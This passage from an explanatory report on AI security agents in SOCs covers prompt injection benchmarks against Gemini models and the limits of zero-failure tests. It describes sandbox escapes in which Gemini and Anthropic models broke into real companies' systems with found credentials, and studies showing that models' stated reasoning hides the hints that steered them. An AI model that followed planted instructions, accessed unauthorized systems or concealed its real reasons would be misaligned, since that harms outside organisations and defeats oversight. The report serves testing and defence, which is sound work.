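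Gemini 2.5 Pro then had the worst result of the 13 models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, with attackers succeeding against it in every scenario. Shi and colleagues had concentrated on attacks that steal data through an agent's tools. The competition also had agents operate a computer through its screen, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly at this. Nobody entered an untrained version for comparison, so the training may still have helped, but it did not give strong protection against new attackers.

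When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours Gemini 3 Pro, since up to 369 of the attacks were in the set because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without those attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would still be at least 36%. The researchers worked for Gray Swan, British and American government institutes, and three of Google's competitors, so the evidence for this improvement does not come from Google alone.

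Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fewer than 1% of the arena's attacks now work on recent Gemini models. They take this as a sign that human testing may be close to its limit. But the figure comes from replaying earlier attacks, so it does not measure how well new human attacks would work.

Kurakin and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger automated attacker. It consists of 16 agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see one another's best attempts. They have up to 320 attempts per scenario and receive a partial score after each one. The goal is always to make the target agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so the test measures whether a model follows planted instructions, not whether it recognises harm. In one scenario, the user asks for a tutoring session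 and the planted text has to make the target agent record particular blood pressure and heart rate readings.

The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.7 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13% | 3% | 1% |
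| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Newer Gemini models did better even against this attacker, so the progress extends beyond the attacks in the arena. However, Gemini 4 Argon is also more capable than the Flash versions, and the experiment does not separate the effect of security training from that of general ability. The attacker succeeded against Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in almost every scenario.

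The attacker was also weaker than it could have been, because these tests used a fixed list of strategies that the researchers had built up against an older Gemini model. When the attacker started with an empty list and added each strategy that worked, the share of scenarios that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted fell from 34% to 5%. An attacker who reuses what worked on earlier targets is therefore much more dangerous, and a test that starts afresh each time will not show this.

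Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally places around Gemini, so the results do not give a failure rate for Google's products. A SOC can test its own system in a similar way by attacking the model alone and then the complete system. The first test shows how much the SOC relies on its other controls, and the second shows whether those controls work.

### What a test with no failures proves

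Suppose each test has the same chance p of failure, and the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 tests without a failure, this 95% upper bound is about 1%. For 25 tests, such as the 25 attacks in Canale's triage experiment that depended on the model, it is about 11%. When the number of tests, n, is larger, the bound is approximately 3/n, so a SOC that wants a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

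The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which they often are not. If testers run 30 texts ten times each and the agent gives the same answer to a text every time, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. When repeated answers agree only partly, a common correction is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per text and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent tests, and the bound is about 5%. Testers have to estimate ρ from earlier results, because a set of tests with no failures can't be used to estimate it.

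A bound on the attack success rate applies only to attacks like those tested, however large the sample. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the weaker attacker in all 100 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on that attacker's success rate. In the same scenarios, the stronger attacker succeeded 13 times with the same number of attempts and 34 times with more.

If u is the share of attacks that are unlike the tested ones, the overall failure rate is

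(1 − u) × p_tested + u × p_untested

Suppose p_tested is at most 1%, but a tenth of real attacks are of an untested kind that always succeeds. The overall success rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. An attacker who discovers the untested kind will use nothing else, so u rises to 1 and the 1% bound no longer matters. The difference between tested and untested kinds can be large, as it was for Canale's detection rules on attack types they had not been tuned on.

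Hidden tests also lose value with use. If developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes, they fit it to those tests, even if they never see what the tests contain. Testers therefore need new attacks for each cycle, ideally from people who did not build the defence.

### Tests that reached real companies

Realistic tests use capable attackers, which can do damage if they escape the test environment. The firm Irregular ran the test in which Anthropic's model stole a security company's credentials, and it had similar failures with models from Google and Meta.

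In a May 2026 test by Irregular, a Gemini model had to obtain information from a fictional company. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, a configuration mistake had given the model internet access, and a real company had the same name as the fictional one. The model worked out a password and entered the real company's service. In two other runs, it found login details for other companies in public repositories and used them to get in.

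Google said the model stopped in all three cases. It told *The Wall Street Journal* that it did not consider the incidents a sign of misalignment or think they required public disclosure, because the companies suffered no harm. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* reports that Irregular informed Google in late July, about two months after the intrusions. Meta has also disclosed that one of its models entered an outside organisation's systems during a test. TechRadar says Irregular ran that test too, but does not describe what Meta's model did.

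Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems on its side, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Google says it worked with the firm on changes to the testing process. Neither statement explains the changes in detail, but the incidents themselves suggest what a safe test needs:

- **A closed network.** Equipment outside the test machines should block every outgoing connection, so that the model cannot change the rules. Before each run, the testers try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and they cancel the run if they succeed.
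- **Names that belong to nobody.** The testers check that no real company uses the fictional name. Internet standards reserve web addresses ending in ".test" for this purpose.
- **A list of permitted targets.** The network should enforce the list, and every password in the environment should be fake. The instructions should also tell the model to stop if it finds anything that is not on the list.
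- **Live monitoring.** Any attempt to connect to an outside system should stop the run automatically and alert a person who knows how to contact the system's owner.

A model's own restraint cannot replace these measures. Gemini stopped, but Anthropic's model wrongly concluded that the real internet was part of the simulation. Falsely telling a model that it has no internet access can make this mistake more likely.

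Tests on a SOC's own agent carry other risks. An agent that falls for a test may disable a real employee's account, so the testers should use dummy accounts and machines or intercept the agent's commands before they take effect. Text planted for a test can stay in the logs, where the working agent may read it weeks later. If analysts close the test alerts as harmless and the company then trains its detector on those decisions, the company poisons its own training data. The testers therefore need to list everything they plant, keep the list where the agent cannot read it, and remove the planted items afterwards.

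### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST is preparing guidance on both protecting AI systems and using them in defence. It published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and invited comments until 30 January 2026. The draft applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which describes the results an organisation should achieve in areas such as detecting attacks and recovering from them.

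ExecutiveGov lists the draft's three focus areas as securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and protecting against attacks that use AI. An AI security agent belongs to the first two, so a SOC has to ask both whether an attacker could take over the agent and whether the agent finds attacks. The draft is not binding and may still change. NIST planned to use the comments for a fuller public draft in 2026.

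## Decision logs and explanations as a check

Adversarial tests cover attacks that testers have thought of. A decision log lets reviewers check how an agent handled the alerts that actually arrived, including the ones it closed.

### One closed alert

Suppose the company from the first section receives another odd web request at night, and two minutes later an unfamiliar program starts on the web server. The agent closes the alert. The log entry might look like this:

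| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Alert | A-2041: odd request to server web-03, then an unfamiliar program on the same server; risk 0.62 |
| Source records | W-883, the request (02:14); U-310, a software update (02:15); P-552, the start of the program (02:16) |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version; triage prompt, version 14 |
| Tools used | Log search for web-03, 02:00–02:30 (2 records); search of update history, 02:00–02:30 (1 record) |
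| Verdict | Benign, confidence 0.93 |
| Cited evidence | P-552, U-310 |
| Stated reason | The program belongs to a scheduled software update |
| Governing rule | Rule 7: the agent may close an alert if its confidence is at least 0.9 and the risk is below 0.9 |
| Human approval | Not required under rule 7 |
| Outcome | Closed at 02:19. Reopened two days later, because U-310 is about a different server, web-02 |

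The model should supply only the verdict, citations, confidence and stated reason to the decision log. Ordinary software should record the rest, because an agent's own account of its actions can be wrong.

A reviewer can see from the entry that the agent received three records, ran two searches and closed the alert under rule 7. The reviewer can also check whether the evidence supports the verdict. Here it doesn't, because an update on web-02 does not explain a new program on web-03.

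The entry does not show what caused the model's verdict. The model also read W-883, which includes browser text written by the request's sender. If that text mentioned a scheduled update, it may have influenced the verdict, even though the stated reason cites only the other two records.

### Checking citations against the records

An automated checker can check citations without using the model's account of its reasoning. It first confirms that each cited record exists and that the agent's searches returned it, then applies a fixed rule for what the records have to show. For the closed alert, the rule could accept an update as the explanation for a new program only if the update record names the same server, lists the program's file and has a time shortly before the program started. U-310 does not name the same server, so the checker could have reopened the alert within seconds.

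In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents document an intrusion. They reconstructed 56 intrusions from published reports and hid them among 16.4 million generated log records, fewer than 0.07% of which belonged to an attack. The agent starts with three unverified leads, only one of which comes from the intrusion. It searches the logs and writes a report that cites records for each action it attributes to the attacker.

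The researchers defined which combinations of records are enough to establish each attack action. In one intrusion, a web server program created a malicious file called error2.aspx. The record of the file's creation identifies the responsible program only by a number, and a second record links that number to the program's name, so a report has to cite both. With complete logs, about 70% of the actions that the logs could establish needed at least two records.

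Some rules also involve timing. To show that a machine contacted an outside server at regular intervals, a report had to cite at least three connections over at least a minute, with the longest gap no more than twice the shortest. For example, gaps of 240 and 171 seconds pass because their ratio is 1.4. One report by DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited three connections with gaps of about 8,945 and 2,184 seconds, a ratio of 4.1, so its citations did not establish a regular pattern. The agent's searches had returned three other connections that would have passed.

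The main comparison tested eleven models on ten of the intrusions, with different parts of the logs available. On average, the agents' searches returned enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attack actions that the available logs could establish, but the evidence cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. The reports therefore cited enough evidence for about 56% of the actions the agents could have documented from their searches (25.0 / 44.3).

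| Model | Searches returned enough evidence | Report cited enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 30.6% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Average of all eleven | 44.3% | 25.0% |

Excluding four older MiniMax models raises the averages to about 57% and 36% but leaves a similar gap. The 25.0% is the share of the attack that the reports documented, not the share of their claims that were true.

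Some omissions are hard to explain by a lack of evidence. In one run, a single search returned 22 records containing everything needed to establish five of the attacker's actions, but the report did not adequately cite the evidence for any of them. The saved output proves that the tool returned the full records, but not that the model used them.

Averages can also hide changes in what a report covers. When Wang and colleagues removed the network logs and kept only those from individual machines, the share of actions with adequate citations fell from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the new reports omitted 35.5% of the actions covered before, even though the remaining logs could still establish them. Newly covered actions offset most of this loss. The two sets of reports came from separate runs, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the change.

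A citation check does not show whether the model interpreted the records correctly. One report cited real records of someone running a command on a machine but wrongly concluded that an outsider had tricked a server into making a request. Another claimed that a program made contact every ten minutes, but the two connections it cited were nearly 75 minutes apart. A fixed rule about intervals can catch the second mistake, but catching the first requires a reviewer who understands the command.

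Closed alerts are harder to check than attack reports because the case for closing one often depends on the absence of records. In Tsegai and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step investigations dismissed nearly every attack alert when all their searches returned nothing. The log therefore has to include each search, with the machine and hours it covered and the number of records it returned. A reviewer can then tell whether a search that found nothing looked on the right server. The rules also have to specify which systems the evidence may come from and exclude text that an attacker could have written.

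### Feature attribution for classifiers

A classifier's score comes without citations to records, so engineers usually explain it by estimating how much each feature contributed, which is called feature attribution. Given an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), an attribution method returns a list r = (r₁, …, r_d), where r_i is the relevance of feature i to the score.

Some methods use the inside of the model. The simplest takes the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these gradients on the way from a baseline x′, such as all zeros, to the actual input:

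r_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here f is the classifier's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The contributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. Suppose a simple detector gives the baseline a score of 0.13 and the odd web request 0.93. The difference is 0.80, of which the unusual characters might contribute 0.50 and the high number of requests 0.30.

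Other methods, such as LIME and SHAP, need only the classifier's outputs. They create many altered copies of the input, for instance by setting some features to zero, and fit a simple weighted sum to the classifier's scores for those copies. The weights serve as the explanation. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to design their backdoors.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files, and one finds security flaws in source code. To test an explanation, the researchers removed the features it ranked highest and measured how far the score for the original verdict fell. The score should fall quickly if those features mattered. Integrated gradients did best on average, and methods that use the network's internal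 workings generally did better than LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, which use only its inputs and outputs.

The methods often gave different results. For the network that finds flaws in code, each one produced a different list of the ten most important features. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA also gave different results when run again on the same input, because they choose the altered copies at random. On average, only about 30% of the top features stayed the same, so an analyst who requested the explanation twice could get two rather different reasons for one verdict. Methods based on the network's internals gave the same answer every time, though that answer could still be wrong.

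Explanations were especially poor for benign verdicts, the kind a missed attack receives. LIME and SHAP test altered copies of an app and need some of them to receive the opposite verdict. Removing a few features often makes a malicious app look benign but rarely makes a benign app look malicious. In one Android collection, only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their copies change to "malicious", which was sometimes enough for a meaningful explanation. For the other apps, the analyst could get an empty explanation.

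Attribution is more useful for finding faults in a classifier than for defending a single verdict. Warnecke and colleagues found that the PDF detector relied heavily on whether a file contained JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the benign ones. An attacker might evade it by hiding the JavaScript or leaving it out. All four networks also relied on features unrelated to security, much as Canale's classifier probably learned patterns produced by particular compilers.

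### How a classifier can hide its reasons

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the owner of a classifier can make these two methods report false reasons. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP create often look unlike any real input, so a second model can learn to recognise them. The owner then deploys a combined classifier e:

- e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real input
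- e(x) = ψ(x) if x looks like an altered copy

The classifier f makes the real decisions using criteria the owner wants to hide, while a second classifier, ψ, uses harmless criteria. The explanation method mostly receives ψ's answers, so its explanation describes ψ.

The researchers tested this on data about criminal justice and credit. In one test, f labelled defendants in Florida as likely or unlikely to reoffend using only their race, while ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set. For 84% of them, SHAP no longer ranked race first. When ψ used two invented features, the success rate against SHAP dropped to 67%.

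In the tests, the attack on LIME did not change any real decisions. The attack on SHAP changed some, and the combined classifier agreed with f on only 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a countermeasure to the attack.

This trick requires control of the classifier, so a dishonest supplier could use it, but an outside attacker who only sends files to a malware detector could not. For example, a supplier might want to hide that its detector approves every file containing a certain text string. With the trick, LIME might attribute the approvals to a legitimate feature, such as a valid signature. A customer who suspects the string can test the product's behaviour without relying on an explanation, by adding the string to known malware and checking whether the verdict changes.

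Outsiders can also attack explanations by changing the input. Warnecke and colleagues describe attacks that make the classifier wrong while the explanation looks normal, and others that change the explanation but not the verdict. These attacks require access to the model's parameters, and researchers had developed them mainly for images, which are easier to alter than working software. Warnecke and colleagues still rated none of the six explanation methods as robust.

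### Whether a model's stated reason is the real one

A language model can produce a written explanation of its verdict, which is easier to read than a list of feature weights. But that explanation can be plausible and still have little to do with how the model reached the verdict.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this at Anthropic with multiple-choice questions. They gave a model each question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so detail is not evidence that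 an explanation is honest.

Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The test also used exam questions rather than alerts. But the hint resembles a cover story, because both are text that can change a model's answer without appearing among the reasons the model gives.

A SOC can run the same kind of experiment on its own alerts. For alert A-2041, the testers replace the browser text in W-883 with ordinary browser text and change nothing else. They run each version 20 times, since the model can give different answers to the same input. If the agent returns "benign" 18 times with the original text and 4 times with the replacement, the text clearly influenced the verdict, whatever reason the agent gave. If the counts are 18 and 17, the text probably mattered little, and the testers can try changing another record.

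This takes 40 runs for one record of one alert, so it makes sense only for a sample of alerts and for serious mistakes. It also needs the exact model, prompt and records from the original decision, which is the main reason the log entry contains these details. If the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model, the testers can only find out how its replacement behaves.

### What security staff want from explanations

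For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022. The participants thought existing explanations, such as lists of important features, helped them check whether a model was working properly. When investigating alerts, they wanted context, including how an alert relates to earlier events and what to do next. Some worried that explanations would overload analysts or mislead them.

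Participants did not always find fixed rules easier to understand than machine learning, particularly when a rule was complicated or someone else had written it. Few named resistance to deliberate attacks as an important factor in choosing a tool. The researchers do not claim that their 18 participants represent the profession, but *SoK* (2022), which evaluated several attribution methods on three security applications, also found that people had trouble using the results, even when the methods worked well technically.

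For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is a reason to provide good explanations, but also a risk, because a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict could stop an analyst from checking it. The study asked participants for their views and did not measure how often explanations misled them.

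Rastogi and colleagues propose matching the amount of detail to the reader. An analyst doing initial triage would see a short summary and a recommended action, and a specialist could open the underlying records and feature weights. A decision log suits this approach because it can store everything and show a little at a time. The summary should link to the records it cites so that the analyst can check one in seconds.

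In a survey by Rapid7, 55% of respondents named visibility into how AI makes decisions as a top expectation of companies that monitor security for them, a service Rapid7 sells. "Visibility" could mean anything from a one-line summary to the full record of searches. People often make the right decision about an alert but give the wrong reason for it, so an analyst's agreement with a model's explanation does not prove that the explanation is correct.

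### How a hash chain exposes later edits

An intruder who gains access to the log can change an entry to hide a mistake that helped them. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length, and even a small change to the text almost always produces a different value. Each log entry stores a hash that covers both the entry and the previous hash:

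h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the content of entry i, h_{i−1} is the hash of the previous entry, ‖ means the two are joined, and H is the hash function.

In a toy version, each entry is a number, and its hash is the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (entry). The first entry uses a previous hash of 0. Someone later changes the second entry from 45 to 46.

| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Correct hash after the edit |
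|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 40 |

The second entry no longer matches its stored hash of 29. If the intruder replaces that hash with 30, the third entry stops matching. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

However, the intruder can also recalculate every later hash. The log then contains the hashes 12, 30 and 40 and is consistent. Only someone who had kept the original final hash, 33, could detect the change. Deleting the newest entries is just as hard to detect, because the shorter chain is still valid.

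The SOC therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to somewhere neither the log's administrators nor the agent can alter it, such as another organisation or storage that permits no overwriting. If it does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection. The outside party receives only hashes, so it learns almost nothing about the alerts.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was logged. If an attacker submits a false error report, as in the Datadog and Sentry demonstrations, the chain preserves the false report. The chain also cannot reveal a decision that the agent never logged. To find such gaps, the SOC can compare the log with an independent count. If the SIEM shows 1,010 closed alerts on a day and the log has entries for only 1,009 of them, someone has to look for the missing entry.

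In the example, the reviewer reopened the alert two days after the original entry. Editing that entry's outcome field would break the chain, so the reviewer should add a new entry that refers to the old one. This also preserves the agent's mistake for later study.

### Privacy, storage and planted text

A complete log is valuable to an intruder because it contains employees' working hours, commands that may include passwords, the contents of suspicious emails, and the rules that determine when an alert closes without human review. The logging software should remove passwords before it writes an entry, and few people should be able to read the full text.

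Data protection law may require the organisation to delete personal details, but deleting them from an entry would break the hash chain. The organisation can instead store the details separately and put only their hash in the chain, so that deleting them leaves the chain intact. If the details include an employee's name, the software should add a long random value to the name before hashing it, and delete that value together with the name. Otherwise, anyone with a staff list could hash every name and find the one that matches.

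Storing the records an agent reads doesn't take much space. In two of the investigations that Wang and colleagues describe, the agents' searches returned 152 and 615 different records. If each record is one kilobyte and the SOC investigates 1,010 alerts a day, as in the first section's example, it must store between 0.15 and 0.62 gigabytes a day, or roughly 28 to 112 gigabytes over six months. A log that contains only record numbers is much smaller, but reviewers can use it only while the original records exist. When Wang and colleagues kept records for just four to eight hours, depending on the source, the remaining records were enough to establish only 65% of the attack actions, compared with 97% with complete logs.

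The log retention period should also allow for incidents that are discovered late. The access to one or more companies in Anthropic's misconfigured tests may have gone unreported for almost four months, and a company that deletes its logs after 90 days could not have reconstructed an event that old.

A SOC may want a second language model to review the log, since people cannot read a thousand entries a day. But any text an attacker planted in the original alerts will reach the second model too, as in the Sentry demonstration. Ordinary software should therefore do as much of the review as possible, for example by checking that the cited records exist and satisfy the rules. If a model reviews the rest, it should not be able to close alerts or change the log, and it should see attacker-written text only where the review needs it. The same limit should apply to the first model's stated reason,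 since that model may have copied planted text into it.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help the provider and the user monitor how it works. Article 12 does not require a stated reason for each decision or a hash chain, so a log can comply and still be of little use for checking a closed alert.

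Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Providers must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use a high-risk system.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

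Most AI security agents will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure, but according to recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. Recitals guide the interpretation of the law but are not binding.

The exception depends on the system's purpose. Annex III also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that looks for dishonest employees could fall under this category if its provider intends managers to use its scores in decisions about promotion or dismissal. An agent that both detects intrusions and controls the pressure in a water network is no longer solely for cybersecurity, so its provider would have to assess whether it is a safety component.
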